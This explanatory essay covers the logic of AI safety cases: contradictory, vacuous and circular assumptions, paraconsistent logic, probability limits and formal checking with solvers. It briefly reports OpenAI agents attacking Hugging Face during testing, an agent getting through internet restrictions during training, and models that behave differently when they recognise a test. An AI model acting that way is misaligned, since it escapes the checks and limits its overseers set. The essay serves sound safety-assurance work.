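# Checking the consistency and validity of assumptions in AI safety cases

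## What a safety case is and what its assumptions do

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a particular use of a system is safe enough. "Assurance case" is the broader term for arguments about any critical property, such as security. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft. Since about 2024, AI developers and government researchers have been adapting them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A regulator or executive uses the case to decide whether the system may run.

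A safety case's assumptions are the statements it relies on without establishing them. Every argument has some. An assumption may be false, for example if the tests were easier than believed. The assumptions may also contradict one another or describe a situation that never arises. Then the safety case provides no information about the system, even if every step of its reasoning is correct. Contradictions can be hard to spot because the conflicting statements may be many pages apart and each may look reasonable alone.

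### One small case, part by part

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through a safety case about cyberattacks, taken from a published template. Its top claim, the statement on which the decision rests, is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two sub-claims support it. The first is that the system would give no real help to attackers who use conventional cyberattacks, in any realistic setting and even without its safeguards. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

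An argument step leads from the sub-claims to the top claim. Here the step splits cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks, addresses each, and draws a conclusion about the whole. This works only if the two categories cover all cyber risk. The statement that they do is a side claim, which justifies the step but doesn't describe the system's design or test results.

Reading side claims literally can reveal gaps. The sub-claim about conventional attacks concerns help to "threat actors", which most readers will take to mean people. An AI agent that breaks into a computer unprompted, by ordinary means, helps no attacker and invents no technique, so on a plain reading neither sub-claim covers it. This gap matters in practice. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, describes a July 2026 hack in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that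 hosts AI models. That attack happened during testing, before any deployment, but the agents had no human attacker to help. A defender of the template could reply that a model too weak to help an attacker is also too weak to attack alone. That may be true, but it is a further claim that the authors would have to state and support.

The evidence sits at the bottom of the case, such as scores on hacking exercises or trials that compare novices with and without the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects what is known or assumed to the claim under investigation. Evidence needs such a rule as much as sub-claims do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes the cyber template because its claim about novel attacks has evidence directly beneath it and no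 argument in between. Readers of such a diagram have to guess why the evidence supports the claim, and therefore have to guess the assumptions too.

One likely assumption in the cyber case is that the testers got the best performance out of the model that anyone could. The same claim would be another sub-claim if the authors supported it with evidence instead of taking it for granted.

Authors usually draw all this as a diagram, in one of two notations. Claims Argument Evidence (CAE) has the parts just described. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses the terms "goals" for claims, "strategies" for argument steps and "solutions" for evidence, and has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Neither notation ensures that an argument is good, so Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for building and examining assurance cases.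 Its users try to make each reasoning step logically valid, weigh the evidence separately, and search systematically for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to join that search with the explicit goal of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

### From nuclear plants to AI training runs

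Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues recount. The offshore oil industry adopted it after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988 and the public inquiry recommended that operators submit safety cases. Aviation, the car industry and healthcare also use them. In these fields, the case is supposed to develop with the system, from early design to decommissioning.

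Safety cases for AI are newer and narrower than the traditional kind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda in 2024 and has since written several templates and sketches, including the cyber template. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition, complain that most of this work justifies a finished model at deployment. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, with pre-release testing as one step among many. They also warn of "paper safety", where the document merely confirms what its authors had already decided.

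At least one developer has moved the safety case earlier, to the training stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation" should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers are to review the case, and each should be able to veto the run. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. Feakins and colleagues found the reverse gap in earlier AI work.

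In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought developers who carried out the whole list would be "miles ahead" of current practice, but doubted that this would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had "introduced". Introducing a process does not establish that the resulting documents meet the standard OpenAI had called aspirational seven weeks earlier.

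At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related proposal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he wants a law requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and allowing regulators to block them. A risk assessment need not be an argument from claims to evidence, but a regulator judging one would presumably want to see the reasoning. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, have sketched a "validator" that government bodies or accredited third parties would use to check submitted safety cases for integrity, completeness and consistency.

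### Valid, sound and consistent

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises (the statements it starts from, including assumptions) are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A set of statements is consistent if they can all be true together.

Logicians use "valid" only for arguments. An assumption is true or false, and its authors may or may not have justified it. Everyday usage blurs these distinctions. People speak of valid assumptions, and the British defence ministry's definition of a safety case, which Feakins and colleagues quote, calls for a "valid case", where "valid" means something like "well-founded".

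Three invented arguments about a model and a set of forty hacking exercises show how the properties come apart.

> No model that fails all forty exercises can write a working exploit. This model failed all forty. Therefore, this model cannot write a working exploit.

(An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software.) This argument is valid, and its premises are consistent, meaning that both could be true together. But suppose some other model failed all forty exercises only because the testers gave it too little time, and later wrote an exploit when it had more. Then the first premise is false and the argument is unsound, so it gives no reason to believe its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true.

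> This model failed all forty exercises. An independent team repeated them and got the same result. Therefore this model cannot write a working exploit.

Even if both premises here are true, and therefore consistent, the argument is invalid, because a model could fail forty exercises and still write an exploit for a program they didn't cover. The independent team's repeat makes the test result more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the model would fail on other programs.

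> The model that customers use is identical to the one the developer tested. The model that customers use differs from the one the developer tested, because of an update last week. Therefore, deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

Classical logic counts this argument as valid. An argument is invalid only if its premises could be true while its conclusion is false, and these two premises can't both be true. Any other conclusion would follow from them just as validly, a rule logicians call explosion. But a sound argument also needs true premises, so no evidence can make an argument with inconsistent premises sound.

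The premises of a sound argument are consistent, because they are all true and so can all be true together. But consistent premises may all be false. Consistency is therefore a weak requirement, but a case that needs all its assumptions cannot be sound if they are inconsistent.

### Deductive and inductive steps

The conclusion of a deductive step must follow from its premises. The split into conventional and novel attacks is deductive, given the side claim that no other kind of cyber risk exists. An inductive step only makes its conclusion likely. The inference from forty failed exercises to a general inability is inductive, and its strength depends on how the exercises relate to the attacks that matter. The exercises are almost never a random sample of those attacks, but even if they were, forty failures out of forty would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success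 rate as high as about 7%.

Authors can turn an inductive step into a deductive one by adding a premise. Apart from the independent repeat, the argument that began "Any model that fails all forty exercises" differs from the invalid argument below it only by including the missing premise. The doubt remains, but it moves from the step, where it is hard to see, to an assumption that someone can examine. Assurance 2.0 largely follows this principle. Its users aim for deductive steps in the body of the argument and use induction only where evidence directly supports a claim.

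AI safety cases need a lot of inductive argument. In traditional fields, according to Lee and colleagues, engineers design a system to a precise specification and can support a mostly deductive argument with design verification, test coverage and formal proofs. Developers of large AI models, by contrast, discover much of what a model can do after training it. They also often lack a fixed standard of correct behaviour, so they argue that the model is no worse than the human or software it replaces.

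Some of the resulting doubt can be put into numbers, and the arithmetic is sobering. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and worked out how confident an assessor would have to be in each to reach 95% confidence in the whole. They used two methods. One multiplies the confidences, on the assumption that the components are independent:

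c⁷ ≥ 0.95, so c ≥ 0.993

The other adds up the doubts and gives nearly the same figure, since seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%. Each component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence, and this is for only a small part of one case. Barrett and colleagues conjecture that such confidence will be very hard to reach when assessors must judge uncertain future events, though they add that several independent arguments for the same claim might help. An author can also weaken the claim from "no cyber risk" to "at most a stated probability of harm above a stated size", and may then defend it with more confidence.

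Neither method detects a contradiction between components. If two of the seven components cannot both be true, the probability that all seven hold is zero. But an assessor who scores each component separately and gives each one 99.3% will still get 95% for the top-level claim.

### What AI cases take for granted

The type of argument determines which assumptions matter most. The cyber case is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model lacks the ability to do the harm. In a control argument, the developer claims that measures around a capable model prevent the harm, and in a trustworthiness argument, that a capable model will not misuse its abilities.

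An inability argument depends on assumptions about the model's abilities and about the tests. A typical assumption about abilities is that a model that fails at easier tasks, such as simple hacking exercises, will also fail at harder attacks. The usual assumption about the tests is that the model behaves during them as it would in use. The Indian Express reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should check this assumption by tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and should set thresholds that block further progress.

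Control arguments depend more on the deployment and on the people who oversee it. They often assume that an agent can reach only the tools and networks its developer has approved. That assumption failed during training at OpenAI in September 2026, when an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to thezvi's account of press reports. A case may also assume that the engineer on call will see an alert and respond before the harm occurs. Sometimes a design change makes such an assumption unnecessary. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as IT之家 describes them, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. Safety then depends on the alarm and the automatic pause working instead of on an engineer being awake.

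Every case also assumes something about how long it will apply, usually that the system in use will remain the one that was assessed. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. Such an update can make the assumption false even though the case itself hasn't changed.

An assumption can also conflict with another part of the same safety case. The testing section may depend on the model staying exactly as it was when tested, while the monitoring section depends on engineers retraining the deployed model whenever the monitor detects misbehavior. Each assumption would pass review on its own, but they cannot both be true once the model has been retrained.

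## Why contradictory assumptions support any conclusion

The conflict over retraining has a simple core. The testing section relies on the statement that the model in use is the one the developer tested. Call this statement P. The monitoring section relies on engineers having retrained the model since then, which makes P false, so the case also relies on not-P. Let Q be any other statement, such as "deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, five lines lead from the two assumptions to Q:

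1. P and not-P. (The case assumes both.)
2. P. (This is half of line 1.)
3. P or Q. (An "or" statement is true if at least one of its halves is true, and line 2 supplies one.)
4. Not-P. (This is the other half of line 1.)
5. Q. (By line 3, at least one of P and Q is true, and by line 4 it isn't P.)

Line 5 uses disjunctive syllogism, which infers B from "A or B" and "not A". People use it when they find a fault by ruling out the other possible causes. Line 3 is hard to fault, because if the model is the tested one, then "the model is the tested one or it will rain tomorrow" must also be true. It looks stranger than Line 5 because people rarely weaken a statement they already hold by adding an unrelated alternative.

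The same five lines prove any statement substituted for Q, including "deploying the model poses an unacceptable cyber risk". An executive could therefore receive two valid proofs from the same assumptions, one concluding that the model is safe and the other that it is unsafe.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered the derivation in the twelfth century. It is now named after C. I. Lewis, who found it independently in the twentieth. Nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion, which became orthodox only towards the end of the nineteenth century, when Boole, Frege and others gave logic a mathematical form.

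The definition of validity gives a shorter explanation. An argument is invalid if it has a counterexample, a possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. No situation makes both P and not-P true, so an argument from these premises has no counterexample. This alone makes it valid, whatever its conclusion.

This explanation also covers conflicts in which nobody writes down a statement and its denial. Suppose a case makes three assumptions:

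- The model in use will stay exactly as tested for three months.
- The monitor will detect some misbehaviour during the first month.
- Engineers will retrain the model within a week of any detection.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. So no situation satisfies them all, and every conclusion follows from them.

### Four ways to prove nothing

Contradictory assumptions are one of several defects that can prevent a valid argument from giving any reason to believe its conclusion. The others can occur even when the assumptions are consistent.

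A safety argument may be about an empty set of cases. In *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, translated the top level of a published safety argument into formal logic. The core of his version is that the system handles every hazard in a certain set. If the set is empty, that statement is true, because the set contains no unhandled hazard. Similarly, the claim that human reviewers examine every conversation an AI monitor marks as critical is true if the developer has set the threshold so high that the monitor never marks any. Hardware engineers call such results vacuous and have automatic tests for them. Rushby's argument has a separate premise that the set contains all the relevant hazards, which he leaves to human judgement. If the set is empty, the whole argument depends on that judgement.

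Some claims are true of any system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* gives an example of an argument that classical logic accepts as valid, which goes from the premise that the moon consists of green cheese to the conclusion that it either is or isn't raining in Ecuador right now. In a safety case, a claim usually becomes empty in this way because of how a term is defined. For example, if the definition of a safeguard failure includes any serious help to an attacker, then "The model gives attackers no serious help unless its safeguards fail" is true of every model, including those with no safeguards. The test results cited for the claim may be excellent, but it would be just as true without them.

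The conclusion may also be hidden among the premises. Barrett and colleagues warn that an argument can still be circular when every step has a valid form. For example, one section of a case might rely on the test results because the model doesn't deceive its testers, while another uses those results to conclude that the model doesn't deceive its testers. Both claims may be true, and the argument may even be sound, but it gives someone who doubts them no reason to accept either.

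The way people read a case can also introduce circularity. Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that some claims make sense only if others are true, just as "x/y is greater than 3" makes sense only if y isn't zero. Readers might therefore assess each sub-claim by assuming that all its neighbours hold, but then they can accept two sub-claims that each rely on the other. Rushby's compromise is to let readers assume only the sub-claims that appear earlier in the same argument step than the one they are assessing.

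Each defect calls for a different question:

| Defect | Can the premises all be true? | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory premises | No | Do the same premises also prove the opposite? |
| No cases in scope | Yes | Can anyone produce one real case? |
| Claim true of any system | Yes | Would the claim still hold for a system known to be dangerous? |
| Conclusion among the premises | Yes, if the conclusion is true | Would someone who doubts the conclusion grant every premise? |

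### Engineers do not reason by explosion

An engineer may object that nobody writing a safety case argues from "the model has changed and hasn't changed" to "therefore it is safe", and that no reviewer would accept the argument. Mathematicians don't argue this way either, and no journal would publish a proof that did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* repeats a joke by the philosopher Mark Colyvan, who "proves" the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, by deriving a contradiction from naive set theory and stopping there.

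Niels Bohr's theory of the atom contained a contradiction. In it, an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy, but the theory also included Maxwell's equations, which require an orbiting electron to radiate. Physicists used the theory selectively and got many useful results from it, without using the contradiction to justify arbitrary conclusions about electrons.

The objection is right about deliberate explosion, but the same derivation can happen by accident when its lines are far apart. Suppose an author writes on page 12 of a safety case, "Every model in service is either unchanged since testing or has passed a second evaluation." The author considers this established because they believe the model is unchanged, but nobody has run a second evaluation. On page 60, another author reports that engineers have retrained the model since testing. A reviewer who combines the two pages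 concludes that the model must have passed a second evaluation. This is the derivation from line 2 to line 5, and a careful person might make every inference in it.

Contradictory assumptions are a greater risk for software than for people, because a program that applies the rules of classical logic can't recognize an absurd result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem in databases, where data-entry mistakes and multiple sources can introduce hidden contradictions that produce spurious answers to queries. Rushby wants to check safety cases with theorem provers, which he reports have repeatedly found flaws in arguments he had considered "cast iron". But a prover given contradictory assumptions will prove the top claim from the contradiction alone. PVS, the prover he used, lists the premises each proof needed. A reader should be suspicious if a proof of safety cites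 two statements about retraining and no test results.

The objection also overlooks that contradictory assumptions can undermine a safety case without any explosion. The argument in the testing section may follow sensibly from the assumption that the model stays the same, and the argument in the monitoring section from the assumption that engineers will retrain it. At least one of these assumptions will be false whatever happens after deployment, so at least one argument will lose its support, and the top claim needs both. Physicists could tolerate the conflict in Bohr's theory partly because they could learn from experiments which predictions to trust. Whoever approves a deployment has to decide without that evidence, because the corresponding experiment is the deployment itself.

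### Logics without explosion

Some logicians think explosion is a defect of classical logic. A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction does not imply every statement. The derivation of explosion is short, and a paraconsistent logic has to reject at least one of its steps. Paraconsistent logicians disagree mostly about which one.

One approach adds a third truth value, "both true and false", and counts statements with that value as true. Let P have this value and let Q be only false. Then not-P is also both, and so is "P or Q". The premises of line 5 all count as true while its conclusion is false, so disjunctive syllogism fails. Classical logic has no such counterexample because it excludes situations in which P and not-P hold together. Using the three-valued logic doesn't commit anyone to the view that contradictions really occur, since "both" may only record that a database has received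 both statements.

In relevance logic, the premises of a valid argument must have a real connection to its conclusion. Explosion fails as a by-product of this requirement, because P and not-P have no such connection to an arbitrary Q. The green-cheese inference fails too. A circular argument still counts as valid, because a statement is relevant to itself.

Both approaches give up disjunctive syllogism, and *Relevance (Relevant) Logics*, an encyclopedia entry, traces much of the criticism of relevance logic to this loss. The loss would also affect engineers, who use the rule whenever they conclude that a fault must be in the model because it isn't in the filter. The three-valued logic also loses modus ponens (from "if A then B" and A, infer B) for the ordinary "if". Relevance logicians keep modus ponens by defining a stricter "if". Adaptive logicians keep the classical rules as defaults and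 withdraw an inference only when the statements it used turn out to involve a contradiction. Most paraconsistent logicians accept classical reasoning wherever the premises are consistent.

For safety cases, modus ponens matters more than disjunctive syllogism. Barrett and colleagues, following Bloomfield and Rushby, recommend building every deductive step from just modus ponens and conjunction introduction, which joins A and B into "A and B". They chose these rules because both are hard to misapply. Neither rule can produce line 3 or line 5, so a case that used nothing else could not derive an arbitrary conclusion from a contradiction. This protection is limited, because a side claim such as "if a model has changed and every model is unchanged or re-evaluated, then this one is re-evaluated" reintroduces disjunctive syllogism. Conjunction introduction can also still join two sub-claims that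 rest on incompatible assumptions.

The logicians Peter Schotch and Ray Jennings developed a more cautious method. It divides the assumptions into the fewest groups that are each consistent, and accepts a conclusion only if it follows from at least one group in every such division. For example, if the assumptions are P, not-P and a third, that the testers got the model's best performance, two groups are enough. The assumption about the testers is accepted because every division includes it in one of the groups. The claim that the model in use can do no better than its test scores is not accepted, because it depends on both P and the assumption about the testers, and one permitted division puts that assumption with not-P. A safety engineer could use this method to find which parts of a case a contradiction has undermined.

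But the method also keeps both P and not-P, each in its own group, so it does not show whether engineers retrained the model. No other paraconsistent logic does either. Schotch and Jennings made a similar complaint about classical logic, using the example of David Hume, who confessed in 1740 that he could neither correct his earlier opinions nor make them consistent. They wrote that it would not have helped to tell him that every sentence would be true if all his opinions were. The most anyone could tell him was that some of his opinions were wrong, which he already knew. Blocking explosion does not identify the false assumption either, so someone has to check the deployment records to find it.

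The case for paraconsistent logic is strongest for large collections of safety records that many people edit and query every day. No general procedure can find every contradiction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so it makes sense to limit the damage from those that remain. The argument has less force for a single document that someone must approve, because a known contradiction is a reason to withhold approval until the authors resolve it. Rushby considers classical logic adequate for safety cases. In his 2015 report, he writes that safety case authors may need to adjust it for inductive arguments but "should not abandon" it. He values its separation of reasoning from subject matter, which means that anyone who accepts "A implies B" and A must accept B, whatever A and B mean. This separation allows a program to check an argument without interpreting its terms, but it also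 allows someone to prove a claim about cyber risk from a contradiction about retraining.

### Contradictions in inductive arguments

Since much of an AI safety case is inductive, one might hope that a contradiction would only weaken the argument. A common measure of an inductive argument's strength is the probability of its conclusion C given its premises E:

Pr(C | E) = Pr(C and E) / Pr(E)

If the premises contradict one another, Pr(E) and Pr(C and E) are both zero. The formula then gives 0/0, so the argument's strength is undefined rather than low. Some theorists avoid the division by taking conditional probability as basic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) mentions. This helps with events that are possible but have probability zero, but not with contradictions. In Karl Popper's version, every statement has probability 1 given a contradiction,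 which is the probabilistic form of explosion.

Assessors who score assumptions one at a time can miss a contradiction, but the scores themselves may give it away. Suppose that n assumptions cannot all be true. Then in every possible situation at least one is false, so at most n − 1 are true. The expected number of true assumptions therefore cannot exceed n − 1 either, and that expected number is simply the sum of their probabilities:

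p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ n − 1

An assessor who separately considers the three assumptions about the unchanged model, the monitor and the retraining might well give each a probability of 0.9. These probabilities sum to 2.7, but the sum can be at most 2 because the three assumptions cannot all be true. At least one probability must be too high, and if all three are equal, none can exceed two thirds.

The same limit follows from a theorem that Patrick Suppes proved in 1966, that the doubt in a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the total doubt in its premises, where a statement's doubt is one minus its probability. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the idea with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, laid lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. They must overlap by at least 0.7, so two statements with those probabilities are both true with a probability of at least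 0.7. Two contradictory statements are like matches that may not overlap, so their lengths can total at most 1. More generally, contradictory premises validly imply a contradiction, whose doubt is 1, so the premises' doubts must total at least 1. Three contradictory premises therefore cannot each have a probability of 0.9, because their doubts would total only 0.3.

The limit is useful when a few assumptions conflict, but much less useful when many do. If two of the seven components in the cyber fragment contradicted each other, their probabilities could total at most 1, but their 99.3% scores total nearly 2. A hundred assumptions at 0.99 each total 99, exactly the limit, so they may be jointly impossible even though each is almost certain. Similarly, each of a million lottery tickets is almost certain to lose, but they cannot all lose if one must win. An assessor should therefore apply the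 limit to the smallest group of conflicting assumptions, which a solver (a program that decides whether statements can all be true) can often isolate. Assumptions within the limit can still be inconsistent. For example, the three retraining assumptions at 0.6 each total only 1.8 but contradict one another.

The paradox of the preface is a related puzzle. A careful writer believes every statement in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. Those beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems reasonable to hold them. A team whose safety case rests on a hundred assumptions is in the same position. If each assumption has a probability of 0.99 and they are independent, the chance that all hundred are true is only about 37%, so the team should admit that at least one is probably false. It should record this as a doubt about each assumption. Adding "at least one of these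 assumptions is false" as a premise would make the premises contradictory, and a theorem prover could then derive anything from them.

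## Writing the assumptions down in a form that can be checked

A solver can compare only the statements someone gives it, and few safety cases set out all their assumptions in one place. Somebody has to collect them, settle what they mean and translate at least some of them into formulas. An invented case shows the work involved. A software company lets an AI agent write changes to its code. The safety case claims that harmful changes, such as ones that open a back door for attackers, will almost never reach the product. It makes four assumptions:

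- A1. A person reviews every change before the company merges it, which means adding it to the code from which the company builds its product.
- A2. Ten reviewers handle at most 40 changes a day each.
- A3. The company merges 1,000 changes a day.
- A4. Review catches 99% of harmful changes.

In a real document these assumptions would probably appear far apart. A1 would be in the description of the safeguards, A2 in a staffing plan and A4 in the results of a trial. A3 might come from a forecast of how much work the agent will save, and its author may never have thought of it as a safety assumption.

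### Making the inventory

The first step is to list the stated assumptions. In GSN diagrams, some assumptions also appear in the boxes for context, justification and evidence, so those boxes need reading too. A3, for example, could easily appear as context.

Unstated assumptions take more work to find. For each argument step, the author asks what else must be true for the conclusion to follow, for example by imagining how the premises could be true and the conclusion false. One step goes from A1 and A4 to the claim that at most 1% of the agent's harmful changes reach the product. This step fails if a manager merges a change that a reviewer has flagged, or if the agent can edit the product without merging anything. It also fails if the harmful changes in the trial were easier to spot than the agent's, or if reviewers read more slowly in the trial than they do at work. The inventory must include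 an assumption that rules out each of these possibilities.

Translation can also expose a missing link. In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby (2013) returned to a published six-paragraph example by Michael Holloway that he had translated three years earlier. Five paragraphs deal with three hazards. Formal verification eliminates one, and fault tree analyses, which work back from a failure to the events that could cause it, show that the other two are rare enough. The sixth paragraph reports that engineers developed the software to certain "integrity levels", or grades of rigour. When Rushby began to write formulas, he noticed that this paragraph was poorly connected to the rest of the argument. He presumed that in a fuller version, the fault tree analyses would depend on a maximum software failure rate, and the integrity levels would ensure that the software did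 not exceed it. A reader could easily miss the gap because a paragraph about careful development seems to belong in a safety case.

Next, each term needs a single meaning. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* illustrates the problem with a tiny program, which concludes that the fictional Desert Bank is next to a river because banks are next to rivers and Desert Bank is a bank. The inference is formally valid because the program processes only the symbol "bank", even though the word means the side of a river in one premise and a financial institution in the other.

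The same mistake could occur in several places in the coding case. "Review" in A1 might mean that someone clicked "approve", while in A4 it means the careful reading done in the trial. The "person" in A1 might be any employee, or only one of the ten reviewers in A2. If A2 counts bundles of edits and A3 counts single edits, a reader has to convert one number before comparing the two. Such ambiguity can hide a real contradiction or create a false one. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role*, an earlier paper by Graydon, says that Tim Kelly introduced context elements into GSN partly so that a goal could point to where its terms are fully defined. Suppose the company defines a change as one request to merge and a review as a full reading by one of the ten reviewers, and states all figures as averages over working days.

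The inventory should also record where each assumption applies and what supports it:

| Assumption | Where it applies | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Every code store the agent can write to | Settings that block unreviewed merges |
| A2 | Working days with a full team | Staffing plan |
| A3 | Working days in the first year | Usage forecast |
| A4 | Changes like those in the trial, read at the same pace | Trial with planted harmful changes |

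Reviewers' ability to keep to the trial's pace depends on how much work they have. This reason to doubt A4 is clear from its entry but not from the bare sentence.

### Assumptions that hold in only one branch

Two parts of a safety case may assume opposite things without harm. Suppose some customers give the agent internet access and others don't. One branch of the argument assumes no access and concludes that the agent cannot send a customer's code to outsiders. Another branch assumes access and reaches the same conclusion from a filter that blocks uploads. Let P be "the agent has no internet access" and C the conclusion, and read the arrow as "if ... then":

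(P → C) and (not-P → C), therefore C

Logicians call this proof by cases. Either P or not-P is true, and each alone leads to C, so the argument never relies on both.

The situation changes if each branch supplies only part of what the top claim needs. Suppose the claim is that the agent cannot leak code (C₁) and that it also receives security updates promptly (C₂). The authors derive C₁ from the lack of internet access and C₂ from having it:

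(P → C₁) and (not-P → C₂), therefore C₁ or C₂

This shows only that one of the two holds. Proving both would require assuming P and not-P together, which is the same mistake as relying on the model to stay unchanged while also relying on engineers to retrain it.

A translator should therefore write a branch's assumption as a condition inside that branch. If the translator lists both P and not-P as free-standing premises, a solver will report a contradiction that the authors never relied on. Checking every branch separately is the opposite mistake, because it misses conflicts between branches that the top claim needs together. The branches must also cover every possibility. For example, "full access" and "no access" leave out a customer who allows a few approved websites.

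Rushby's 2013 paper contains a more debatable use of proof by cases. Holloway's example has two protection systems, and a sceptical reviewer might worry that both will fail at once. Rushby imagines developers who offer two arguments that the design handles this hazard. One is based on how rigorously engineers developed each system, and the other on experience with a similar system elsewhere. He gives each argument a defeater, a doubt that a reviewer can switch on to disable the argument. With both defeaters on, the proof of safety fails. If the reviewers instead add the premise that at most one of the doubts is justified, the proof succeeds, because at least one argument holds in every case.

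The logic is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the added premise. "Not both" needs its own evidence, because a single misunderstanding of the hazard could undermine both arguments. Rushby also cautions that someone must check, for each setting of the defeaters, that the premises still in force don't contradict one another. He could do this by inspection in his small example, but wants a program to do it in larger ones.

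### From words to formulas

Let m be the number of changes the company merges per day and r the number its ten reviewers review. Let h be the number of harmful changes among those they review and c the number of these that they catch. The four assumptions then become:

- A1: m ≤ r
- A2: r ≤ 10 × 40
- A3: m = 1,000
- A4: c ≥ 0.99 × h

The formula for A1 contains less information than the sentence, which is about individual changes and the order in which they are reviewed and merged. A fuller translation would be "for every change x, if the company merges x, then one of the ten reviewers has already reviewed x". The inequality follows from this version if the figures are averages over a period long enough that changes reviewed before it began make no difference.

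Leaving out detail is often an advantage. Rushby recommends writing the knowledge about the world that a safety case relies on as constraints, or limits on what can happen, instead of importing an engineer's simulation. A simulation of a car's brakes gives the exact deceleration in any circumstances, while the safety case may need only the maximum stopping distance. People should find it easier to settle doubts about one limit than about all the equations behind it. A2 is such a constraint, because it caps the reviewers' output without describing how they work.

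Some assumptions contain no numbers, and others depend on someone's judgement of a document. For these, Rushby suggested in 2010 using symbols that have no meaning to the program apart from the statements people make about them. One such symbol, good_doc, records that a reviewer has accepted a document. Applied to A4, it gives:

good_doc(review_trial) → c ≥ 0.99 × h

A proof can use the 99% figure only after someone has read the trial report and added "good_doc(review_trial)" as a premise. The company could use one version of "good_doc" for its own staff and another for the regulator, so that a reader can see whose approval a proof depends on. The program records that a person has assessed the report, and which conclusions could no longer be proved if that person withdrew their approval, but it doesn't assess the report itself.

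Language models can now draft such translations. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025) presents ARc, which turns background rules, such as a written policy, into formulas and then checks statements against them. It keeps the policy's formulas separate from those for the statements, so people can vet the policy's formulas once, using automatic error checks, generated test cases and their own reading, and then reuse them. According to the paper, most comparable systems check only for syntax errors and basic properties, such as whether the formulas can all be true together. Those checks don't establish that a translation is faithful. If a model mistranslates A2 as "at least 40 changes a day each", the formulas could be consistent even if the original sentences were not. Someone who knows what the sentences were meant to say has to compare them with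 the formulas line by line.

### Is the translation worth the effort?

Rushby argues for formalising safety cases partly because of their size. A case for a real system typically comes with thousands of pages of documents, diagrams, analyses and tests. He asks how confident anyone could be that a human reviewer would notice a slight change that made a sound case unsound. Software is better suited to finding such errors because the arguments are large but simple. Solvers can often handle problems with hundreds of variables and thousands of constraints in seconds, and his prover, PVS, checked Holloway's example in seconds too. If software checks the logic, expert reviewers can concentrate on whether the premises are true. Rushby calls doubt about the reasoning "logic doubt" and doubt about the premises "epistemic doubt", and claims that formal tools can largely eliminate only logic doubt. He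 also suggests that software could use the formulas to generate monitors that check whether certain assumptions still hold after deployment.

Patrick Graydon searched four digital libraries to find out whether anyone had shown these benefits. He found twenty papers, including Rushby's, that proposed or discussed formalising safety arguments or similar ones. As early as 1992, Forder had suggested that formal statements would let software detect inconsistencies in safety arguments automatically. Six of the twenty papers claimed or implied that mechanical checking justifies more confidence in an argument's conclusion, but Graydon found no substantial evidence for this in any of them.

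He also found no good evidence that safety arguments contain the errors formalisation would catch. A program can detect formal fallacies, which are errors visible in the form of an argument alone, such as contradictory premises. Only one paper tried to show that such errors occur in practice. It cited a review by William Greenwell and colleagues of three safety arguments, which recorded 45 fallacies of seven kinds, none of them strictly formal. The most common were using the wrong reasons for a claim (16) and ambiguous language (10).

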